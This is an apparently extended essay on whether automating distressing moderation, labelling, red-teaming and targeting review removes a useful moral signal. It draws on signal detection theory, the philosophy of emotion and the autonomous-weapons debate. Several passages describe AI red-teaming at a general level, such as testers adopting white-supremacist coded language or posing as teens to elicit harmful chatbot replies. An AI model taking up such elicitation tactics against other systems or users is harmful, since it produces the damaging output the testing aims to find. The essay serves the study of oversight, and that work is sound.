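# Does automating distressing review work remove a moral signal that oversight depends on?

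## What is distressing review work, and what would make distress a signal?

Review work means checking content, AI outputs or proposed actions and deciding whether to allow them. Moderators do it for social media companies, data labellers and red-teamers for AI developers, and targeting officers for armed forces. Much of what they check causes disgust, fear, pity, guilt or anger. Here, *distress* means any of these reactions to the reviewed material.

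Employers tend to treat distress as an occupational injury, with reason, since moderators suffer psychological harm at high rates. The usual remedies are to soften the material or automate its review. But the distress may be useful, because a reviewer who feels sick looking at a case may have noticed something that a calm reviewer or software would miss. Sparing reviewers this distress weakens a company's checks if that happens often, but if it hardly ever happens, the distress does only harm.

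### Four jobs

At TikTok, software checks every video before it goes up. According to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, the video appears if the software finds no violation. If the software finds a violation with high confidence, it deletes the video by itself, mostly in clear-cut categories such as nudity. Doubtful cases go to a moderator, who removes the video or lets it through. Moderators also handle users' reports and appeals, and recheck videos that are becoming popular.

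Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years. Ouazar said moderators see pornography, terrorist material, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm, accidents and cruelty to animals. Most people can scroll past such things, but a former Facebook moderator quoted in *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, had to watch to the end and find the exact point where a video broke a policy.

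A moderator has to catch content that breaks a written rule. This content overlaps with what is harmful and with what is upsetting, but is not the same as either. War footage in a news report can be horrible but still permitted. A fraudster's polite message does real damage without disgusting anyone.

A data labeller judges material so that a model can learn from the judgement. Covalen, a contractor to Meta, employs people to check the output of Meta's AI models against the company's rules on dangerous and illegal content, according to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’: Hundreds of Workers Training Meta’s AI Could Be Laid Off*. One Covalen employee described each action as "the perfect decision for the AI to emulate". Labellers look for much the same things as moderators, but a moderator's mistake affects one post, while a mistake shared by enough labellers becomes part of how the model behaves.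 When disgust shapes a label, the model learns the resulting judgement but not the disgust.

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to American war games in which some of the military's own people played the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as a loop in which the tester plays a malicious actor, draws out a harmful answer, documents it and how much harm it could do, and starts again. A tester might adopt the coded language of white supremacists to see whether the model will write racist material. On one Meta project, hundreds of contractors opened fake accounts as under-18s, tested how rival companies' chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex, and logged the replies in spreadsheets,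 according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*.

A red-teamer has to catch harmful behaviour that real users could also provoke. They may miss it because they never try the prompt that triggers it, or because they see the output and don't recognise what is wrong with it. Distress could plausibly help them recognise harmful output, but it is less obvious how it would help them think of the prompt.

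Red-teamers' distress is also harder to interpret because they help make the material, while moderators mostly observe what others have made. A red-teamer's guilt about their part in a role-play may have little to do with how dangerous the output is. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes research on red-teamers' mental health as limited. Not everyone finds the work upsetting. Pendse and colleagues note that the testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

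An officer who approves targets works from a file that typically names the person or building, gives the intelligence behind the identification, and estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The officer therefore needs to catch errors such as a mistaken identity, outdated information, an overlooked family in the next room, or a death toll out of proportion to the military gain. In some forces, the file now comes from a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks decisions for a person to formally approve.

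Unlike everyone else described so far, this officer decides before the harm happens. A moderator sees harm that somebody has already done and filmed, while the officer may never see it.

### Shielding, advice and removal

Automating this work can mean at least three changes, and each interferes with a reviewer's reactions at a different point.

Shielding makes the material less vivid but leaves the decision to a human reviewer. RMIT reports that Meta lets its reviewers blur images and remove the colour.

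Machine advice gives the reviewer an assessment of the material without altering it. TikTok has software that picks out items in a video's frames that may break a rule, so that the moderator knows where to look. Decision-support systems in targeting go further and propose the decision itself. The reviewer may feel the same as they would have without the advice, but can now weigh that feeling against it.

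The third change is to remove the reviewer, so that no person looks before the decision takes effect.

In practice, advice, shielding and removal overlap. TikTok uses language models to pull factual claims out of videos so that moderators can assess the claims directly. This advises moderators on which part of the video matters, and it is also a kind of shielding, because a written claim is much milder than the video. Removal also changes the work of the moderators who stay. TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators took down as shocking or graphic fell by 60% over 2024, as software took on more of them. A company can take most of the distress out of moderation and still keep many moderators, so headcount is a poor measure of how much distress has gone.

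### How far automation has gone in moderation

Meta has used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, while paying people from firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In March 2026, Meta announced plans to rely less on outside vendors and to deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each once it consistently outperforms current methods (Meta, 2026). It lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the work better suited to technology. People will keep a role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

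*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that language models had already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta. That share excludes moderation that was already automated, which was much of the total. For certain types of content, AI was to handle 90% of tasks by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models were more accurate than human reviewers, though some employees think the company is moving too fast.

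The removal counts TikTok publishes each quarter show a jump in the share of removed videos that automated systems identified and deleted. Between April and June 2025 the share was 87%, or about 164 million of about 189 million videos, according to The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. It was the same at the end of that year, at 152.6 million of 175.3 million, according to Music In Africa's *TikTok removed more than 820 000 videos in Kenya*. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached almost 97%, or 178.0 million of 184.0 million, according to IT-Online. Elton reports more than 97% of 188 million for the second quarter.

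Removals that did not come from automated detection fell from about 25 million a quarter to about 6 million in less than a year, with nearly all of the drop between two consecutive quarters. Some of the drop may be due to changes in record-keeping. TikTok's American service passed to a separate company in January 2026, which could have lowered the count, as could a change in how TikTok counts removals.

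These percentages are shares of removals, so they leave out videos that a moderator watched and allowed. They also cover different kinds of content. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review in the second half of 2025, but that figure includes comments, ads and product listings as well as videos.

The layoffs are real, but they are an imprecise measure of automation. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) counts 300 people dismissed from moderation in London in August 2025, weeks after 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. It also puts TikTok's planned cuts in Ireland in July 2026 at 667 jobs, 40% of its staff there. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of about 300 for Dublin. *TikTok shutters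 Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a round of American cuts that also affects moderation staff.

TikTok did not attribute the July cuts to AI. It spoke of centralising its workforce in a few hubs, and Israel reports that the platforms are moving part of the work to cheaper countries. Where this has happened, other workers now experience the distress.

### Counting errors

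Whether distress helps a reviewer find errors depends on how it affects two kinds of mistake, missing a case that is wrong and objecting to one that is not. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, is a standard way to separate the two. It sorts each yes-or-no judgement by whether the case was wrong and whether the reviewer objected. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 1,000 cases, 100 of them wrong.

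| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Case is wrong (100) | Hit: 84 | Miss: 16 |
| Case is acceptable (900) | False alarm: 143 | Correct rejection: 757 |

In this example, the reviewer catches 84% of the wrong cases (the recall) and objects to 16% of the acceptable cases (the false-alarm rate).

Published figures often measure something other than recall or the false-alarm rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put correct removals at more than 90% of all removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. The false-alarm rate is the share of all acceptable content that is wrongly removed. Since Meta wrongly removed less than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content that users produced, its false-alarm rate must have been tiny. Neither figure includes the violating content that Meta missed, so recall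 can't be calculated from them.

The counts in the table come from a simple model. Suppose every case causes a reaction of some strength *R*, and the reviewer objects when *R* passes a fixed level *t*:

*R* = *a·w* + *b* + *e*

Here *w* is 1 for a wrong case and 0 for an acceptable one, *b* is the reaction that any case causes, *a* is the extra reaction that wrongness causes, and *e* is random variation with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation *σ*. The threshold *t* is how strong the evidence or feeling must be before the reviewer objects. Sensitivity is how well the reaction separates wrong cases from acceptable ones, which in this model is *a*/*σ*. The table uses *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *σ* = 1 and *t* = 1.

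If the reviewer becomes more upset by everything, so that *b* rises to 0.5, hits rise from 84 to 93 and false alarms from 143 to 278. Sensitivity stays at exactly 2, so the reviewer objects more readily but is no better at telling wrong from acceptable. Counting only hits would make this change look like an improvement. Lowering *t* to 0.5 without changing the reviewer's feelings would have produced the same numbers.

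Another reviewer reacts more strongly to the wrong cases only, so *a* rises to 2.5. This reviewer also catches 93, and the false alarms stay at 143, which is a gain in sensitivity. The two reviewers catch the same number, so evidence that upset reviewers catch more doesn't by itself show that being upset helps them tell wrong cases from acceptable ones. Showing that also requires knowing how many acceptable cases they flagged.

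### What distress might be for

The strongest claim for distress is that it helps reviewers find errors. This is true only if distress is sensitive to errors, meaning that wrong cases cause more distress than acceptable ones.

A different claim is that distress restrains harmful acts. An officer who dreads what a strike will do may ask for another check or refuse. The dread lowers the officer's threshold for objecting but doesn't improve their ability to tell good targets from bad. It can still be useful if wrongly approving a strike is much worse than wrongly delaying one. Anyone who defends distress this way has to accept the false alarms that come with it, including lawful strikes that never happen and the consequences of not carrying them out.

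The defence does not carry over well to moderation, because a moderator's objection is itself an action that takes down somebody's post. An upset moderator who objects readily is, if anything, less restrained.

Lastly, distress might make the people responsible for a harm bear some of its burden. This could matter for fairness and accountability even if it never changed a decision. Again, this fits the officer, who authorises the harm, better than the moderator. The moderator mostly bears the burden of other people's conduct, having neither made the video nor designed the system that recommends it, and often works for a contractor at some distance from the people who did.

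### From the case to the decision

For distress to reveal an error, what is wrong must first be visible in the case, the reviewer must then react to it, and that reaction must influence a decision.

In many cases, distress can't signal a problem because the reviewer can't see the problem in the material. A targeting file with the wrong man's name and a clean summary of the intelligence looks just like a file with the right name, so a reviewer's feelings can't distinguish them. The same goes for much online fraud. Meta gives the example of a stolen account, where a login from a new location is followed by a changed password and then edits to the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer and gives them no reason to be distressed.

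Reviewers sometimes see harmful material without feeling distressed by it. Early social media platforms relied almost entirely on reviewers' reactions to decide what to remove, with a rule that Gillespie and colleagues quote as "Feel bad? Take it down". The first people to apply such rules were often the companies' own engineers and other employees, who were not much like their users. Platforms that began this way often underestimated the harms faced by women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities.

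People can also feel distress when nobody is being harmed. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she answered wrongly. They knew she was not real but still showed bodily and behavioural signs of stress. Even when the learner appeared only as text, the stress was measurable, though weaker. This reaction to the appearance of harm may suit a red-teamer, whose job concerns what an output *could* do, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to treat distress as evidence of actual harm.

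The reaction must then influence the decision. A moderator can be sure that something is badly wrong with a video but find no policy that it breaks. The problem is worse for *unease*, a milder sense that something is wrong, whether or not the reviewer can say what, because a form that asks for a reason has nowhere to record it. Machine advice interferes mainly at this point, since the reviewer must weigh a feeling against a recommendation. Shielding interferes earlier, by reducing how much the case shows or how strongly the reviewer responds.

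Even a reaction that gets all the way through adds something only if the reviewer would otherwise have decided differently. A reviewer can tell that a beheading video breaks the rules without feeling ill. Suppose the invented reviewer's reasoning alone has a sensitivity of 2, and distress alone has a sensitivity of 1. If the two are statistically independent and the reviewer weighs them optimally, the combined sensitivity is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.24. With the threshold midway between the two kinds of case, hits rise from 84 to 87 and false alarms fall from 143 to 119. The gain is real but modest, and it shrinks towards zero the more the distress repeats what the reviewer already knew.

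Fatigue is a separate category, although it also feels bad and comes from the work. It is a loss of alertness or effort caused by long or repetitive reviewing rather than by the particular case. In the model above, a tired reviewer has a different *b* or a larger *σ* for wrong and acceptable cases alike, so fatigue carries no information about whether a particular video should come down. It does carry information about the reviewer, which a supervisor could use, for instance by ordering a second look at decisions made in the last hour of a shift. But a moderator who feels awful while watching the four-hundredth video of the day may not know whether the feeling comes from that video or from the long day.

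## Why would distress carry moral information?

Distress can help a reviewer find errors only if it is a reaction to something in the case that can be accurate or inaccurate, unlike a bodily upset such as seasickness. Many philosophers think emotions in general are reactions of this kind. Their opponents often accept this but dispute how often emotions are accurate.

### Emotions as perceptions

Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that an emotion is a kind of perception. Someone who fears a dog perceives it as dangerous, as they might see a tomato as red. Like other perceptions, emotions arise without our choosing them, respond to our surroundings and can be mistaken. Both can also persist after we learn that they are mistaken. The lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a person can stay afraid of a spider they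 know to be harmless.

On this view, an emotion supports a belief unless there is reason to doubt the emotion. Someone who sees a wall that looks red has reason to believe it is red, unless they learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Likewise, a moderator's pity for a person in a video is some reason to think that somebody is wronging that person. The pity stops being a reason if the moderator learns that the scene is staged, and it is a weaker reason at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

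Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), treats moral emotions as judgements in which thought and feeling are inseparable. She applies this view to technological risk. People who resent a risk that experts call small may have noticed that nobody asked for their consent or that somebody else gets the benefit, and an estimate of expected deaths includes neither fact. Roeser accepts that such feelings can mislead, and wants people to check them against facts, arguments and other feelings, such as sympathy for people on the other side of the question.

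In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady argues that emotions are not evidence in the way perceptions are, because we ask people for reasons for their fear but not for seeing something as red. A dog's bared teeth justify fear of it, and once we have noticed the teeth, the fear is no further evidence. Brady thinks emotions are useful mainly because they keep our attention on something until we find out what is wrong with it.

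Directing attention is a smaller role for distress, but it fits review work well. A reviewer who feels uneasy rewinds the video or asks for a second source, then decides based on what they find. This role also makes the feeling easier to replace, because random second checks or a software alert can direct attention too.

### Williams, Arendt and Kass

Bernard Williams described two cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone keener will take it. Jim, a traveller in South America, meets a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one.

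A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would tell both men to accept. Their horror would count only as one more bad consequence, and a small one compared with the loss of nineteen lives. Williams replied that such feelings are part of how people relate morally to the world, so people who treat their own horror as a mere side effect give up part of their moral outlook. An employer who records distress only as an occupational injury treats it much as Williams's utilitarian does.

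But Jim's case also counts against using distress to find errors. Williams thought that George should refuse, but that Jim should probably shoot. If so, Jim should go ahead and is still right to be horrified, because killing an innocent person is horrifying even when it is his best option. An officer who approves a justified strike that will kill a child should also be distressed. Distress can therefore accurately reflect a harm without indicating that the decision is mistaken. This makes it a weaker sign of error in settings like war, where many acceptable decisions are also terrible.

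Hannah Arendt, reporting on the trial of a Nazi official in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), wrote of the "animal pity" that normal people feel in the presence of physical suffering. She thought the Nazi leadership found this pity harder to overcome than conscience. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, overcame it by directing the killers' pity toward themselves, so that they dwelt on the horrible things their duty made them watch rather than the horrible things they did to people.

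Arendt's account is the best support here for the idea that distress can add something to rules and beliefs. The killers had orders and an ideology that presented the killing as right, but they still felt pity, which was a sign that it was wrong. Once they came to see that pity as a hardship of the job, it restrained very few of them. A welfare programme that treats a moderator's distress only as the moderator's problem also shifts attention from the victim to the viewer, though for far better motives.

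Leon Kass went further in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. Most people are revolted by father-daughter incest, sex with animals and eating human flesh, but can't fully explain why. Kass thought it would be odd to distrust their revulsion just because they can't explain it. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

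He chose only examples that his readers already condemn, so he counts the cases where revulsion was right and leaves out those where it was wrong. Marriage between black and white people, for example, once revolted many Americans at least as strongly.

The same dispute has come up over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to kill without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, answered that a "Yuck factor" is a notoriously unreliable guide, since people can be disgusted by harmless things and unmoved by real moral problems. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, did what Brady would recommend and looked for what might justify the widespread intuition against these weapons. The grounds he found were weaker than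 critics had sometimes maintained, but in his view still strong enough to support a ban. He based his conclusion on those grounds rather than on the intuition that led him to look for them.

### Disgust and empathy

Distress covers several emotions, and some may be much better evidence of wrongdoing than others. Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argues that disgust is about contamination, not harm. Its typical objects are bodily waste, decay and whatever has touched them, all of which remind us that we are animals and will die. People also extend it to groups they look down on, as they have to Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes. An angry person, by contrast, thinks that somebody has done wrongful damage, and others can check whether that happened. Nussbaum concludes that disgust should never be a basis for law, though anger sometimes can be.

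The legal scholar Dan Kahan defended disgust in *The Progressive Appropriation of Disgust* (1999). He argued that people can learn to be disgusted by different things, and that disgust expresses condemnation of cruelty more forcefully than other emotions do. Even if he is right, a reviewer needs to tell cruelty from other unpleasant sights, and a surgical video can be as disgusting as a torture video. Experiments can test whether people's disgust distinguishes the two.

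Pity is at least about somebody's suffering, but Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor moral guide, because it favors people who are close, attractive or similar to us and is insensitive to how many people are suffering. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, whose participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Those who tried to imagine her feelings were much more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children who presumably needed treatment more. Bloom prefers a more detached concern for others, guided by reasoning.

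Roeser would correct one feeling with another, for instance by imagining the other children on the list. This works when the reviewer knows who else is affected. A moderator can see the injured man in a war video, but not the people who would have learned of a war crime from it, so pity on its own favours taking the video down. In targeting, the spotlight may do some good. The file gives civilians as an estimated number, which makes them easier to neglect, and an officer who pictures them as people corrects for that.

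### Would war be better without emotion?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons, several of them about emotion. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target has not been clearly identified. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It also need not share the tendency of people under stress to force new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a likely example of this tendency. He expects robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly.

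His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Those who had seen heavy combat or had mental health problems were similarly more likely to report it, so the survey can't isolate the effect of anger.

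Arkin also recognises that emotion can restrain people, and acknowledges that long-distance weapons allow a "numbed killing" without regret. Arkin and Ulam's *An ethical adaptor* (2009) described a prototype that uses a function called guilt to change a robot's behaviour while it operates, and suggested extending the method to compassion and empathy. If this works, restraint may not require anybody to suffer. But the robot would still need a way to detect the harm it had done, and a reviewer's distress is supposed to help identify such harm.

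Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, thinks Arkin is wrong about what causes war crimes. Ordinary people commit atrocities when institutions train them to see others as inferior, and most harm to civilians comes from mistakes, "collateral damage" and practices that armies have come to treat as normal. Removing angry soldiers leaves these causes in place. It also removes an inhibition, because an attacker face to face with someone can see whether they are young, frightened or wounded, while the target is still hypothetical to a commander launching an autonomous weapon.

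Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), develop this into a general case against killing by system. They use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people lose their inhibitions against violence. An authority's approval replaces their own judgement (authorization). The work becomes a series of small procedural steps, with fewer moments when a moral question might come up (routinization). And they stop seeing the victims as people (dehumanization). Renic and Schwarz find these processes in Britain's sweeps of the countryside during the Boer War, with their weekly "bag" of killed and captured, in the American body counts in Vietnam, and in the American drone programme. According to an intelligence source they quote, a drone target was just a "selector" to an analyst, who stopped using the person's name.

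They expect autonomous weapons to intensify all of this, with the machine's apparent superiority replacing a commander's order. They admit that humans are not a foolproof safeguard, but they think people who commit violence should understand what they are doing, recognise when to stop, and be able to stop.

Renic and Schwarz's history supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. People made the decisions in every one of these campaigns, with whatever feelings people normally have. If a system can suppress those feelings or make them irrelevant, adding a human reviewer to an automated system won't necessarily bring them back. Renic and Schwarz also picked campaigns that went badly. To show that dispassion was to blame, they would have to compare these with equally systematic campaigns that stayed within moral limits.

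One of their footnotes bears more directly on reviewers. They write that the dehumanization in the drone programme happened mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of the strikes themselves describe intimacy and psychological strain. This fits the idea that people who see more of the harm feel more. But the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller points out that not everyone who kills is burdened by it afterwards, citing studies that found much lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat.

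Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't swayed by bad emotions. He grants that emotions can sometimes guide people well, but cites studies of how strong emotions affect soldiers in combat. High anxiety made experienced infantry shoot 20 to 40% less accurately. On a realistic training course, soldiers under high stress shot at more targets, friend or foe, because they had lowered their threshold for shooting without getting better at telling the two apart.

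Much of this evidence is about people who fear for their own lives, or who are exhausted and under physical strain. A moderator at a desk is in neither position, and neither are many targeting officers. A more applicable finding is that anger from one situation makes people inclined to blame someone in the next, even someone who had nothing to do with the first. A moderator who has just watched a man beat a dog may judge the next video too harshly.

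Heller has several objections to relying on compassion. One is that the laws of war never require a soldier to spare an enemy who is a lawful target, so a machine could comply with them without compassion. Another is that mercy can endanger a soldier's own side. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his side where their trenches were.

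His most damaging objection is that soldiers often kill civilians by mistake. He cites an estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and compassion for civilians does little for someone the soldier takes for a fighter. The objection also counts against Arkin, because if most civilians die by mistake, removing rage won't save many of them either, except where rage caused the mistake. A reviewer faces the same problem with the targeting file that names the wrong man. The objection matters less where the wrong is visible, as when the file mentions a family next door that nobody has counted.

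A good reply to the legal objection is that the laws of war generally permit force without ever making it a duty, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* points out. A commander may hold back out of compassion, or to make reconciliation easier later. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that strict compliance itself makes machines incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the law. *Battlefield Mercy*, an article on soldiers who spare their enemies, adds that what moves them to do so, such as empathy and the enemy's vulnerability, can also help armies get soldiers to follow the rules.

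Whether distress helps reviewers find errors depends partly on what counts as an error. An officer who stops a lawful but cruel strike because it sickens them has raised a false alarm by the legal standard but caught a real error by a moral one. The same ambiguity arises in content moderation, where company policy takes the place of the law. Researchers who score reviewers only against written rules will count some of their best objections as mistakes.

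In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic reply to Heller, denying that the critics' case depends on an ideal soldier. They argue that the laws of war suit flawed humans because they were written with flawed humans in mind. They also think it matters that a machine has no conception of what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is. They accuse Heller of idealising machines by comparing real soldiers with machines as their makers advertise them. Heller's figure of nearly 95% for recognising weapons came from a promotional video for a product for finding concealed guns in places like shopping malls.

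In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes that companies exaggerate. He then asks why a machine's failure to understand death should make war more violent, and says that Schwarz and Renic never explain this. He considers the question empirical, and says he will happily join the campaign to ban autonomous weapons if they can't comply with the law better than soldiers.

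Schwarz and Renic are right about the promotional figures, but this objection weakens as the software improves, so it can't be a lasting defence of human distress. Heller is right that somebody needs to explain how feeling the weight of a death leads to fewer wrongful deaths. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, suggests that empathy and caution help people notice nuance when it is hard to tell who is a civilian or how much harm is too much. That is plausible, but Wilson supports it mainly with other scholars' opinions and gives no measurements. Even lawyers have engaged little with the role of emotions, according to Opinio Juris' *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions* (2024).

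### The argument in numbered steps

Someone who thinks that automation removes a useful signal needs all of the following to be true.

1. Distress can be a reason to believe that a case is wrong, or at least to look at it again. (Philosophical)
2. In a fair share of wrong cases, the reviewer can see what is wrong. (Empirical)
3. Those cases cause more distress than acceptable ones do. (Empirical)
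4. Distress leads reviewers to catch some wrong cases that they would otherwise have missed. (Empirical)
5. When they object, their organisation listens. (Empirical)
6. Automating or softening the work removes this benefit, and nothing else makes up for it. (Empirical, though designers can change the answer)
7. The benefit outweighs the false alarms and the suffering of the reviewers. (Partly empirical, partly moral)

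It follows that automating or softening the work makes things worse overall. This conclusion considers distress only as a way of finding errors, and doesn't settle whether it is also valuable as a restraint or as a burden on those responsible.

Tappolet and Roeser argue for premise 1, and even Brady's weaker form of it is hard to deny. But the premise is only that emotions are sometimes evidence, so even weak evidence would satisfy it. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, 100 of them wrong, and suppose that a reviewer is distressed by 30 of the wrong cases and 180 of the 900 acceptable ones. A distressing case then has a one in seven chance of being wrong, compared with one in ten for cases in general, so the distress is evidence of error. But if the reviewer's ordinary reasoning would have caught 25 of those 30 anyway, distress can help them catch at most five more. A reviewer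 who objected to every distressing case would also object to 180 acceptable ones.

The claim that oversight *depends* on distress is much stronger. It means that without distress, reviewers would miss so many wrong cases that the checks would fail, and that no checklist, second reviewer or software could compensate. None of the philosophers discussed here establishes this, and everyday examples give reason to doubt it. Pathologists find tumours without feeling dread at each slide, and fraud investigators do useful work on material that upsets nobody.

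The signal argument is most plausible for visible wrongs that no rule yet describes. In those cases the reviewer has no policy to apply and the software may have no examples to learn from, so the reviewer's feeling that something is wrong could be the first sign anyone gets. How often that happens is an empirical question.

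## Does distress track what is wrong, or only what is unpleasant?

That argument's third premise, that wrong cases cause more distress than acceptable ones, is hard to check by watching reviewers work. Much rule-breaking content is also unpleasant to look at, so a moderator who reacted only to blood would still find many rule-breaking videos upsetting. Experimenters can separate wrongness from unpleasantness, for instance by having people do something horrible that hurts nobody. Researchers can also gather evidence in hospitals by recording when staff felt that something was wrong and then checking what happened to the patient.

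### What unease is worth

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 10,000 proposed decisions, 100 of them wrong. The reviewer feels uneasy about 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, which comes to 555 decisions, 60 wrong and 495 right. A decision that causes unease has about an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for decisions in general.

Most of this unease is a false alarm, because right decisions are so much more common than wrong ones. It is still useful for choosing which decisions to recheck. A second reviewer who rechecked those 555 decisions would find 60 errors, compared with five or six in 555 decisions picked at random.

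Now suppose that the reviewer's unease is a response to gore rather than error, and that gore is equally common among right and wrong decisions. The reviewer still feels uneasy 555 times, but the second reviewer would find about as many errors by picking cases at random. If most errors are in cases without gore, such as fraud or a targeting file with the wrong name, random picking would find more.

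| What the unease follows | Wrong decisions that cause unease | Right decisions that cause unease | Chance that a decision causing unease is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 60 | 495 | 10.8% |
| Mostly gore, partly error | 20 | 535 | 3.6% |
| Gore, equally common in right and wrong decisions | 6 | 549 | 1.1% |
| Gore, rarer in wrong decisions | 2 | 553 | 0.4% |

The reviewer is uneasy equally often in every row, so a manager can't tell the rows apart by asking how upsetting the work is. Someone would have to recheck a sample of the decisions that caused unease and a sample of those that didn't, then compare the error rates.

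### Pretend violence and gruesome photographs

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish between reacting to what happens to a victim and reacting to the act itself. Someone who recoils from the stabbing of a boy may be reacting to what happens to the boy or to the act of stabbing. If the reaction came only from concern for the victim, it should disappear when there is no victim.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this on 108 people in three groups. The first group carried out five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar but harmless movements, such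 as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The experimenter stressed each time that the attack was pretend and would hurt nobody.

The researchers measured the resistance of participants' blood vessels, which rises under negative stress. It rose by an average of 75 units in people waiting to attack, even though they knew the attack was harmless. The average rise was 34 units in those waiting to watch and 29 in the harmless group.

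The watchers were in a position more like a moderator's. They reported as much negative feeling as the attackers did, and more than the harmless group, but their blood vessels had reacted hardly more than those of people about to cut cardboard bread. What reviewers say they feel and what their bodies do may therefore give different answers about how distressing the work is. The attackers were closer to red-teamers, who also act out harm that they know is not real. (The physiological results leave out 33 of the 108 participants, because of equipment failures and similar problems.)

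Taking part in the pretend violence made no difference to how people later judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to hide a family from enemy soldiers. People with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to harm one person to save several, but the correlation was modest (−0.32). In a separate experiment, the same researchers found a similar correlation for bodily reactions to counting backwards in sevens. Someone who reacts strongly to mental arithmetic presumably reacts strongly in general, so their reluctance to endorse harm is little evidence of whether a particular harm is wrong.

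Cushman and colleagues point out that a harmful act may also cause no aversion. Signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb does not look or feel like violence, so even someone who knows exactly what will follow may feel none. They didn't test this idea. An officer who approves a strike on a screen is in much the same position.

Both failures make sense if people learn the aversion from experience. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes how people can come to feel bad about actions that previously produced bad outcomes, even when they know the outcome will be harmless this time. If so, distress should be a fair guide to familiar kinds of harm but a poor guide to unusual ones. This is a problem for the signal argument, which is most plausible for wrongs that no rule yet describes. For example, a new kind of cruelty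 will upset a reviewer if it resembles the old kinds, but a new kind of fraud probably won't.

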